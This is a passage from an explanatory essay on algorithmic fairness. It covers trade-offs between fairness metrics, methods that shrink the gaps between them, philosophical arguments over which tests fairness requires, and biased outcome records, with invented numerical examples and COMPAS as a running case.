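The proofs rule out a gap of zero on every fairness measure, but a gap of one percentage point matters less than a gap of twenty. Later research has examined how large the gaps must be and who is made worse off by shrinking them. Some combinations of measures can still be satisfied exactly. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven common measures and identifies twelve such combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which none of the other measures can be added. A designer who wants four of the seven must therefore accept a gap on at least one of them.

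### An accounting identity for the gaps

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the gaps add up to a total that depends only on the score's accuracy and on how the groups' outcomes differ. The result covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

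- *Imbalance* is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. It has two parts, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it.
- *Miscalibration* is the gap between the groups' outcome frequencies among people with the same score, summed over all scores.
- *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.
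- The *difference in group share* is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

Each gap on the left has weight q × a(1 − a), where q is the share of the population with that outcome or score and a is group A's share of those people. A gap therefore counts most when many people have that outcome or score and the groups are equally represented among them.

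The invented example meets the conditions. Its mean squared error is 0.16. Group A makes up 500 of the 820 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 without it (42.4%), a difference of 0.186. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of 0.0298. Miscalibration is zero, so the total comes entirely from imbalance. Among people with the outcome, the gap in average scores is 0.18 and its weight is 0.0976, which gives 0.0176. Among people without it, the gap is 0.085 and its weight is 0.144, which gives 0.0122, for a sum of 0.0298.

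The total arises because an imperfect score understates differences in outcomes. Across both groups, people with the outcome have an average score of 0.61 and people without it 0.27, a gap of only 0.34. If people with the same outcome had the same average score in both groups, the 18-point difference in base rates would produce a difference of about 6 points in the groups' average scores. Calibration requires the full 18, so the other 12 have to come from imbalance, meaning that people with the same outcome are scored differently in the two groups. A designer can avoid that only by letting the average scores differ by less than the base rates do, which is miscalibration.

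The total is zero only in the two cases that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem allows, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Otherwise, halving the mean squared error halves the total. A repair that leaves the error unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another, and a repair that adds error increases the total. The previous section described a rule that, partly by random choice, gives both groups in the example a false positive rate of about 13.5% and a false negative rate of about 46%. Under Elzayn and Goldin's version of the identity for yes-or-no decisions, removing the imbalance this way raises the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.196 and the total from 0.0298 to 0.0365, all of it now in the gaps between the groups' predictive values.

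The same pattern appeared in tests on four public datasets, including COMPAS. As Elzayn and Goldin gave their models more features, the error and the total fell together, close to the predicted line. They then tried standard fairness corrections from two software libraries. Those that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other, and most corrections also made the models somewhat less accurate.

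A low total does not prove fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier case of two groups with equal base rates but unequally informative scores, the total is zero, yet people without the outcome score 0.16 higher on average in one group than in the other. Because of the weights, unfairness to a small minority also barely affects the total. If group B had 10 members instead of 1,000, with the same rates, the total would be about 26 times smaller, though each member would fare just as badly.

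When the outcome is an amount, an imperfect score can also be calibrated in both groups and treat people with the same outcome alike, even if the groups' average outcomes differ. Suppose a lender predicts what fraction of a loan each person will repay, all fractions are equally common, and the lender can tell from the data only whether a person's fraction is above one half. Each person then gets a score of 0.75 or 0.25, the average for that half. If group A makes up 90% of the people at every fraction above one half and 10% at every fraction below, this score, adapted from an example by Elzayn and Goldin, meets both conditions. Real data will rarely allow this, since group membership must not help predict repayment once the lender knows which half a person falls in.

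### How large the error gaps must be

The total sets no minimum for any single gap. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, derives one for error rates under two conditions. A given score must correspond to the same outcome frequency in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher frequencies, and the group with the higher base rate must be more and more over-represented as scores rise. With one threshold for everybody, at least one of the following then holds:

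- The ratio of the groups' false negative rates is at least the ratio of their base rates.
- The ratio of their false positive rates is at least the ratio of their shares without the outcome.

Camp found that the COMPAS scores roughly meet both conditions. In ProPublica's counts, the two ratios were 1.70 and 1.91, compared with minimums of 1.31 and 1.25. The minimum is reached only in special cases, such as when the groups' score distributions differ only among people whose outcomes are certain, so the excess is not evidence of avoidable bias. Camp warns against using the minimum to set an expected range.

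### Accepting small gaps on several tests

A regulator might tolerate a gap of, say, five points on each test. Whether any rule can meet that standard depends on the figures in each case. In the previous section's case of better data on group B, the predictive values and false negative rates were equal, but the false positive rates differed by 10.6 points. That gap can be spread across all three measures. If the predictive values are 82.5% in group A and 77.5% in group B, and the false negative rates are 22.5% and 17.5%, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 16.4% and 11.3%. All three gaps are then about five points. Had the base rates been 50% and 45%, the original gap would have been only 3.6 points, already within the limit.

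*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) concludes from experiments that fairness on several metrics without a loss of accuracy is "much more attainable than previously believed". It leaves open how to find a model that achieves this.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that sorts people into bins by score and moves them between bins with probabilities that depend on their group. The user sets separate caps on the violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The program then searches for the smallest movement of scores that keeps all three violations within their caps. The scores stay close to the original ones, but the method gives up exact equality on every test. The burden falls on the people whose scores move, in some versions by a random draw.

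In one comparison, this method cut the demographic parity violation from 0.021 to 0.011 and the equalized odds violation from 0.033 to 0.014. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a random person with the outcome outscored a random person without it, went from 83.2% to 83.1%. The predictive parity violation rose from 0.147 to 0.155. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the trade-offs between definitions can be negligible. That seems too strong, because they measure the worst gap in any single bin, and small gaps can add up across bins. If group A has one percentage point more of its members than group B in each of five bins above a threshold, the shares flagged differ by five points.

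### Keeping calibration and equalizing one kind of error

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examine how much of equalized odds can be kept when calibration is exact in each group. They measure errors by average scores, as in the balance conditions. They find that the groups can be equal in only one respect, which can be the average score among people without the outcome, the average score among people with it, or a weighted sum of the two errors. Two such equalities at once again require perfect prediction.

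The designer reaches the one equality by withholding information. A computer picks members of the better-predicted group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, because the people picked have the outcome at that rate. In the example, people with the outcome average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Replacing half of group A's scores with 0.5 lowers its average to 0.59. To reach 0.50, the designer would have to replace every score in group A, and the scores would then no longer distinguish between its members. This would also widen the gap between the groups' averages for people without the outcome from 0.085 to 0.265.

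The loss of accuracy falls entirely on the better-predicted group, and within it on people chosen at random. Pleiss and colleagues themselves call this unsatisfactory, but they prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors unless someone can improve the predictions for the other group. In their experiments, equalizing one error rate between men and women in an income-prediction task widened the gap in the other. On the COMPAS data, the adjustment was impossible because matching the false positive measure for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate. A heart-disease task needed little change, but only because the weighted errors of middle-aged and older patients were already almost equal.

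### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

In *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020) propose a less drastic relaxation, which requires the score to be calibrated within groups but the error rates to be equal only in the decisions made from it. They assume the decision-maker flags everyone whose score is above a known threshold t. A rule with equal error rates can then come from a calibrated score if, in each group, at least a fraction t of the flagged people have the outcome and less than a fraction t of the unflagged people do.

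The designer first finds a rule with equal error rates, then gives each person a new score equal to how often the outcome occurs among people in the same group who received the same decision. In the example, the equal-error rule yields scores of 0.80 and 0.35 in group A and 0.65 and 0.20 in group B. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and a decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5 will reproduce the equal error rates without looking at anyone's group. With a threshold of 0.7 the method fails because flagged people in group B score only 0.65, and the only equal-error rule left would flag nobody.

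The method gives up predictive parity and some information. About 162 people in group A who originally scored 0.8 now score 0.35, and about 65 people in group B who scored 0.2 now score 0.65. If the flag means detention, the 65 are now detained, though only 13 of them would reoffend. If it means a loan, the 162 are now refused, though 130 of them would repay. The share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 73%. A decision-maker who could see the original scores would have reason to ignore the new ones.

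Richer data can make the price smaller. Lazar and Vijaykumar used a US household survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, and compared people with more and less education:

| | Reliable payers approved (more / less education) | Unreliable payers approved (more / less education) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate score | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 |
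| All features, equal error rates | 71.3% / 71.3% | 30.7% / 30.7% | 0.542 |
| Financial features only | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.591 |

Equal error rates raised the lender's loss by about 5%. Among reliable payers, the approval rate fell by eight percentage points for those with more education and rose by five for those with less. Leaving out sensitive information was worse for the lender and for reliable payers in both groups. The published version, *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021), reports that the method also removed the error-rate gaps from COMPAS while preserving calibration. This does not contradict the failure that Pleiss and colleagues found on COMPAS data, because they required equal average scores, not just equal decisions.

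### When people respond to the rule

All these repairs treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty's proposal, described in the previous section, equalizes them by varying the stakes between groups. The incentive to comply depends on the error rates as well as the stakes. If a favourable decision is worth $1,000, and 80% of people who comply get it compared with 30% of those who do not, complying gains a person $500 on average. Everyone who can comply for less than $500 will do so.

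The proposal requires that people know roughly how the rule works and can choose their behaviour before it classifies them. The institution must be able to set different stakes for different groups, and must know enough about their costs to choose the right stakes. Penn and Patty consider the model suitable for tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits, but not for past crimes. It also fits the standard examples in this literature poorly. A court decides on release before the defendant has a chance to reoffend, and a bank decides on a loan before the borrower repays, so the later behaviour cannot affect the decision. The assumptions are plausible where the outcome is a matter of choice and the rule is public, which is true of only some of the decisions in dispute.

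The same stakes for both groups can sometimes produce equal compliance. This requires a cost level below which the same share of each group can comply, and no such level exists when one group faces higher costs throughout. Even when one exists, the result may be unattractive. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any incentive. The only common stakes that equalize compliance penalize it, reducing it to 16% in both groups. In another example, 50% and 16% would comply without incentives, and common stakes raise both to 84%.

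### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off without helping the other. Withholding scores is an ordinary case. The fall to 16% goes further because it makes both groups worse off.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than 2026) explains why the temptation arises. Suppose the best possible rule still makes errors on 20% of one group, because its members' outcomes are hard to predict, but on only 5% of everyone else. If the harder group is a fifth of the population, the overall error rate is 8%. Requiring equal error rates raises it to at least 20%, because the harder group's rate cannot go any lower. The paper proves this for any non-negative loss function, and shows that the minimum may come from the task itself or from a model too simple to capture the group's pattern. If the model is the cause, a better one can help, but more data of the same kind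 cannot.

Than draws too strong a conclusion from another theorem in the paper, which concerns learning from limited data. Under this theorem, every learning method has some situation in which one group's expected cost is at least a quarter of the other's. Equal costs would also satisfy this bound, so it does not establish that either group fares worse. A coin toss, for example, has the same error rate in every group. Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the bound on errors behind this argument applies equally to learners with no fairness requirement. The more modest point that small groups supply fewer examples to learn from is sound.

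Levelling up is usually possible too, but without better information it has its own costs. Suppose that the flag in the example is a loan and the bank wants equal false negative rates. It can refuse more people in group A or accept more in group B. The table compares these options with the original rule and with the one that equalizes both error rates (numbers of people are rounded):

| Rule | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in positive predictive values | Loans to people who repay (A / B) | Loans to people who default |
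|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1 points | 30 points | 0 | 400 / 160 | 140 |
| Refuse more of group A | 6.6 points | 0 | 0 | 250 / 160 | 103 |
| Equalize both error rates | 0 | 0 | 14.7 points | 270 / 173 | 159 |
| Accept more of group B | 42.4 points | 0 | 42.4 points | 400 / 256 | 524 |

Refusing more of group A narrows or closes two gaps and opens none, but 150 people who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. Equalizing both error rates is not much better, since it hurts 130 reliable borrowers in group A and helps 13 in group B. Accepting more of group B helps 96 reliable borrowers there but leads to 384 more defaults, which harm the bank and often the borrowers too.

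A loss to the better-treated group is levelling down only if nobody else gains from it. If a college has a fixed number of places, a place refused to one applicant goes to another. Levelling down is more likely where nothing is scarce, as with medical diagnoses or the accuracy of a risk score. Collecting better data on the worse-predicted group avoids levelling down, and Pleiss and colleagues recommend it for COMPAS, but it takes time and money and may not succeed.

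### Who chooses among the remaining gaps

The severity of the conflict can be measured in each case. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 45% and the scores are accurate, a court might find the remaining gaps too small to argue about, but it would not with the base rates and accuracy of COMPAS. An institution that cites the impossibility proofs should therefore be able to report how small it could have made the gap and what it would have had to give up to do so.

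Someone still has to choose among the trade-offs that these methods measure. Hsu and colleagues' program needs someone to set the three caps before it can run. When error rates cannot be made equal, using Lazar and Vijaykumar's method requires deciding how much weight to give error gaps relative to the decision-maker's losses. Elzayn and Goldin say that their identity cannot determine which division of the total is ethically right. In the lending example, a bank that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would keep the original rule, but reliable borrowers in group B do best when the bank accepts more of their group.

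## Which tests fairness requires

The impossibility theorem creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires passing each of the conflicting tests. If fairness does not require one of them, a decision-maker can fail that test without treating anyone unfairly. Most of the dispute concerns equalized odds, because few writers defend demographic parity as a general requirement.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and checks which tests it fails. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a test, fairness does not require passing that test.

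In Hedden's case, everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It uses the one relevant fact and not the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

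Suppose each room holds 20 people and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 12 coins have the label 0.75 and 8 have the label 0.125, so 9 of the first kind and 1 of the second land heads. In room B, 10 coins have the label 0.6 and 10 have the label 0.4, so 6 and 4 land heads. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, yet the rooms differ on ten of Hedden's eleven criteria:

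| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
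| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Number flagged divided by number with the outcome | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The exception is calibration within groups, which the predictor cannot fail because each score is the coin's true chance. Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten tests. The predictor seems perfectly fair, not just fair on balance, so failing those tests does not make it even slightly unfair. Attaching prizes or penalties to the predictions would not change this conclusion. Failing one of the ten tests may still be evidence of some other fault.

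The case does not prove that fairness requires calibration. Hedden finds the requirement plausible because without it the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. But calibration can conflict with blindness to group membership, and Hedden would then give up blindness. For example, if the coins had no labels, and every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, a calibrated predictor would have to use the room.

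### What the coins leave out

Unlike room membership, race has a social history, and it influences both how people behave and what their records contain. Hedden accepts this but points out that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. That is correct, but critics of COMPAS don't need one. They can hold that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups with a history of mistreatment, and a case about rooms cannot refute that.

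In a second version of the argument, a calibrated tool scores real people with real criminal records, who are then sorted into rooms at random. Here too the tool can fail the other tests without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But random sorting guarantees that the room had no influence on the records, and it makes large gaps in error rates unlikely when the groups are large. If each room held 20 people, chance could put most of those whose records are easy to predict in one room, but with thousands in each, the mix of people would be almost the same, and so would the error rates. A large and lasting gap between two big populations must therefore have a cause other than chance, and whether the gap is unfair may depend on that cause.

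Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to a different feature of the case, which is that a coin's bias can be found by tossing that coin many times. A court cannot release the same defendant many times, so a tool like COMPAS has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of setting a driver's insurance premium, one based only on the driver's own record and the other on the records of people of the same age and gender. They argue that the second is wrong unless something justifies it, because it does not treat the driver as an individual. Large benefits might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might ensure this.

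This leaves open whether fairness requires equalized odds, and Viganò and colleagues claim no more than that. The source of the data also probably doesn't matter so much. Suppose the number on each label came from tossing a thousand other coins from the same mould once each. The scores would then rest on data about other people's coins, but the predictor would seem no less fair.

### Why error rates can differ without bias

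The error gaps in the coin case come from the distribution of risk. Most coins in room A are far from 0.5 and easy to call, while all those in room B are close to it, so the same rule makes twice as many mistakes in room B. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel call this problem *infra-marginality* in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). People near the threshold are the marginal cases, and comparing them across groups shows whether a decision-maker demands the same evidence from each group. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone.

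For the same reason, an institution can improve an error rate without helping anybody. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that arresting more innocent people and classifying them as low risk lowers the false positive rate. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the rule wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome in group A (20%) and 40 of the 680 in group B (5.9%). If the police arrested another 1,200 harmless people from group A and all of them scored low, group A's rate would fall to 100/1,700 (5.9%), equal to group B's, but the rule would still wrongly flag the same 100 people.

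Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. On this view, a decision procedure is fair if its threshold gives proper weight to the interests of the people it might wrong. Under the earlier formula, the threshold is 0.5 when the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If wrongful detention did twice as much harm to members of one group, their threshold should rise to about 0.67. Long thinks detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for them whatever the base rates. Equalizing false positive rates instead means moving the thresholds because the base rates differ, even if the errors do the same harm in both groups.

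Long thinks calibration matters because a miscalibrated score has the same effect as setting different thresholds for different groups. If a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, a court that detained everyone with an 8 would detain Black defendants on weaker evidence.

Long's main example is a course with two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in each section. But 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, whose A paper got a B in Section 2, complains that an A paper was four times as likely to get the wrong grade there as in Section 1. Long replies that the teacher used the same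 rubric for everyone and that a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in both sections. Long concludes that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1, and so has no complaint that the grading was unfair to Section 2.

The example doesn't explain why a larger share of the A papers got a B in Section 2. If the teacher were equally good at recognizing an A paper in both sections, that share would be the same in each, and a B would be less reliable in Section 1. For the Bs to be equally reliable, either the A papers in Section 2 were harder to recognize, perhaps because they were closer to a B, or the teacher marked them more harshly, perhaps because the teacher expected less of that section. Filbert can reasonably ask which it was.

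The claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer the other section is also less convincing outside the classroom. Moving Filbert to Section 1 would not change the paper, but a Black defendant might have had a shorter arrest record if they had been white.

Long's other arguments are stronger. Suppose the state gave people with high scores a cash payment instead of detaining them. Equal false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Long suspects that requiring equal rates looks right for COMPAS only because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one.

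Long also explains why people find equal false positive rates appealing. When a decision-maker knows who is harmless but must burden some of them anyway, fairness does require that each have an equal chance of being burdened. If 150 people are short enough for a caving trip with 120 places, each should have the same 20% chance of missing out. But a court does not know which defendants are harmless.

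### The case for equal error rates

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive values concern what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official should do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby caught rabies from a bat in the house but still treat the baby, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In both cases, the right action depends on both the belief and the harm a mistake would do.

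Hellman describes an exam on which As and Cs are each about as reliable for women as for men. For example, well-prepared students earn 75% of the women's As and 76% of the men's. Yet 58% of the well-prepared men get a C, compared with 9% of the well-prepared women. A test for predictive parity would not detect this gap, which the well-prepared men would surely want explained.

Hellman recommends measuring the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, as a sign of how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. A court that followed this principle only for white defendants would be discriminating by race. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but about half of it for white defendants.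 It looks as if wrongly labelling a defendant high risk mattered less when the defendant was Black.

Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how risky the people in each group are. In the coin case, the same rule produces a ratio of 3 in one room and 1 in the other. A difference in the ratio between a mistreated group and others is therefore a reason to investigate, not unfairness in itself. The data may be biased, or using accurate data may compound an earlier injustice. Suppose people who were abused as children reoffend more often, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The prediction is correct, but the board makes these prisoners worse off because somebody wronged them.

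Some of these mistakes might also benefit other members of the same group. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that what matters is whether crime control does a minority as a whole more good than harm, since the victims of violent crime are often the same race as the offender. Hellman replies that unskilled men looking for work face less competition when well-prepared men wrongly get a C on the exam, but that this does not make the exam fair to the well-prepared men.

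The distinction between belief and action does not settle the dispute, because officials act on what they believe. As Long's example of the score of 8 shows, miscalibration can lead directly to unequal treatment. But calibrated scores can still be seriously unfair. If a bank ignored everything it knew about individuals in group B and gave them all a score of 0.32, their base rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, nobody in group B would get a loan, although 320 of them would repay it. The false negative rate would be 100% in group B and 20% in group A, and that gap should alert an auditor to what the bank had done.

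The philosopher Michele Loi and co-authors later defended something close to equalized odds. They argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm depending on a morally arbitrary trait such as race. If repaying is what justifies a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group. But a lender might say that only the risk it can estimate today justifies the decision. Then people with equal risk must have equal chances, and one threshold for everybody is fair. The disagreement is over whether fair treatment depends on what people will actually do or on what the decision-maker can know about them.

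### Attempts to reconcile the tests

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, tries to keep both equalized odds and predictive parity, arguing that they no longer conflict if they apply to matched groups. *Matching*, a method from causal inference, pairs members of two groups who are alike in relevant respects and leaves out anyone without a partner.

In the invented example, pairing people with the same score leaves 200 people who score 0.8 and 500 who score 0.2 in each group. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 40/440 = 9.1% and a false negative rate of 100/260 = 38.5%, and the positive predictive value is still 80%. The original gaps arose only because a larger share of group A has high scores.

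The result depends on what the analyst matches on. Any score calibrated within groups will pass if the analyst matches on the score itself, so a demanding test must match on facts that justify different scores. Even then, if police arrest members of one group more readily, matching on arrest records would hide the bias.

Beigang also separates predictive fairness from allocative fairness. A prediction is meant to be accurate, so it is unfair if it is systematically wrong about one group, while a decision is unfair if it distributes something good or bad unjustly. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) takes the stricter view that only decision systems are properly called fair or unfair, because decisions, unlike predictions, have consequences for people's lives.

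If calibration is a standard for predictions and equal error rates are a standard for decisions, the two need not be rival definitions of fairness. Lazar and Vijaykumar's method, described in the previous section, meets both standards by applying calibration to its predictions and equal error rates to its decisions. But decisions also have predictive values, and the method had to let these differ between groups, so equal error rates and equal predictive values still conflict for decisions.

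In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker requirement, that the groups' average scores should differ by as much as their base rates do. Every score that is calibrated within groups meets it. So does the coin predictor, because its average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. A score that exaggerated the difference between two groups would fail. But meeting the requirement is not sufficient for fairness. If someone swapped the scores in group A, giving 0.2 to the 500 people who should have 0.8 and 0.8 to the other 500, the average would still be 0.5 and the scores would pass.

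Recent work considers whether the conflict could be removed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) discusses Otto Sahlgren's suggestion that the debate draw on philosophical work about feasibility. The theorem applies only while predictions are imperfect and base rates differ. A judge cannot change either before tomorrow's hearing, but a government might narrow the difference in base rates over twenty years. Removing the conflict could therefore be a reasonable goal for the government even though it is impossible for the judge.

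### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all take the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose police arrest 60% of reoffenders in one group and 40% in another. A calibrated 24% risk of arrest then corresponds to a 40% risk of reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second. A court that applied the same threshold to both groups would be stricter with the first, even though the scores would be perfectly calibrated to arrests. Long thinks COMPAS probably has this kind of fault, and notes that its user guide contains no reminder that rearrest and reoffending differ.

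The problem is older than machine learning. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which Hellman cites, Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21, arguing that young men drove drunk more often. Justice William Brennan doubted the arrest figures, suggesting that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home.

The best-known modern case comes from *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money went to the care of Black patients than to that of equally ill white patients, so at the same score Black patients were sicker. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients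 selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study found the problem by using records of the patients' chronic illnesses, since cost data alone would not have revealed it.

One remedy is to predict an outcome that has more reliable data. For crime, some scholars recommend using only arrests for serious violence, which depend less on where police patrol. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that it may be impossible to measure some risks without racial distortion, and that the state must not use such risks to justify coercion. Mismeasurement is also the best argument for demographic parity, since that test doesn't use the outcome. If an auditor has good reason to think two groups are equally ill or equally law-abiding, comparing the share of each group that is flagged is safer than relying on a biased record.

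### Whether formal tests are the wrong target

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Barocas and Hardt, doubts that the choice between tests matters much. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a given county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed the disparity or its cause.

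Narayanan also objects that comparing groups leaves out other wrongs. Even if COMPAS had equal error rates, courts would still be using it to jail people for crimes they had not committed. Hiring software could treat every group the same and still be useless. Companies that sell it advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One such product gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video.

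Narayanan also doesn't think scholars should decide how large a disparity is acceptable. In 2016, an investigation found that white residents were over twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. The company said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should determine how far a company must make up for centuries of injustice, and somebody could write a fairness definition to match almost any answer.

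In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green blames the dilemma on examining one decision in isolation. Green recommends asking why the groups' base rates differ and why a bad score does so much damage, then trying to reduce both the difference and the damage. Mayson proposes a way to reduce the damage, which is for the state to respond to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. A higher false positive rate for Black defendants would burden them much less if a high score led to help rather than jail.

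Hedden replies to this kind of criticism that one instrument need not solve every problem. A city that wants less traffic and less inequality can charge all drivers to enter the centre and cut taxes for low earners, instead of designing one charge to do both. Similarly, a state can require fair predictions and pursue social reform separately. Hedden admits that people who choose algorithms often have no power over taxes or criminal law. They may then have good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

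Formal tests are also useful for judging whole institutions. An auditor can count errors in the final decisions about who went to jail instead of errors in the scores. In Kentucky, researchers found the problem by comparing release rates by race and county, which is itself a statistical comparison between groups. The impossibility theorem applies to such comparisons too.

Narayanan grants that testing for bias has had some successes. Amazon dropped a résumé-screening tool that turned out to be biased by gender, and a UK police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan, Barocas and Hardt hold that fairness metrics can help diagnose discrimination but should never be constraints a system must satisfy. That is close to Hellman's view of unequal error ratios, and Hedden allows that a failed test may be evidence of unfairness.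 But a diagnosis may not be enough to decide what to do. A court might find that its error gap comes entirely from accurately recorded differences in risk, and still have to decide whether to act on differences that past injustice helped create.

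## What superhuman fairness means

The methods described so far reduce the conflict between fairness metrics, but somebody still has to decide how much each metric counts. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) proposes a way to avoid that decision. People already make many of the judgements a machine would make, though imperfectly, so a machine could aim to match or beat them on every metric at once. Someone who cares mostly about error rates and someone who cares mostly about equal shares would then both prefer the machine, without having to settle their disagreement. Asking them for their preferences would not settle that disagreement, because nobody has said whose preferences should prevail.

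### Doing at least as well as people on every measure

Superhuman fairness is based on *Pareto dominance*. One set of decisions Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every listed measure and better on at least one. The comparison uses whole sets of decisions because error rates and gaps between groups can't be calculated from a single decision.

Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the listed measures, each defined so that lower is better. A machine is *γ-superhuman* if, for a randomly drawn set of human decisions,

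P(f_k(machine) ≤ f_k(human) for every measure k) ≥ γ

With γ = 0.9, the machine matches or beats people on every listed measure at once in at least nine out of ten comparisons. Doing worse on one measure is enough to lose a comparison, so a machine that always wins on three measures but does worse on the fourth half the time has a γ of at most 0.5. Anyone who never benefits when a listed measure gets worse will prefer the machine's decisions at least a fraction γ of the time.

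In the earlier invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 members each, 500 people in group A and 320 in group B have the outcome, and the machine flags everyone who scores 0.8. Suppose a human panel judges the same 2,000 people and flags 500 in group A, 350 of them correctly, and 250 in group B, 150 of them correctly.

| Measure | Panel | Machine | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 28.5% | 20% | machine |
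| False positive rate, group A | 30% | 20% | machine |
| False positive rate, group B | 14.7% | 5.9% | machine |
| False negative rate, group A | 30% | 20% | machine |
| False negative rate, group B | 53.1% | 50% | machine |
| Positive predictive value, group A | 70% | 80% | machine |
| Positive predictive value, group B | 60% | 80% | machine |
| Gap in false positive rates | 15.3 points | 14.1 points | machine |
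| Gap in positive predictive values | 10 points | 0 | machine |
| Gap in shares flagged | 25 points | 30 points | panel |
| Gap in false negative rates | 23.1 points | 30 points | panel |

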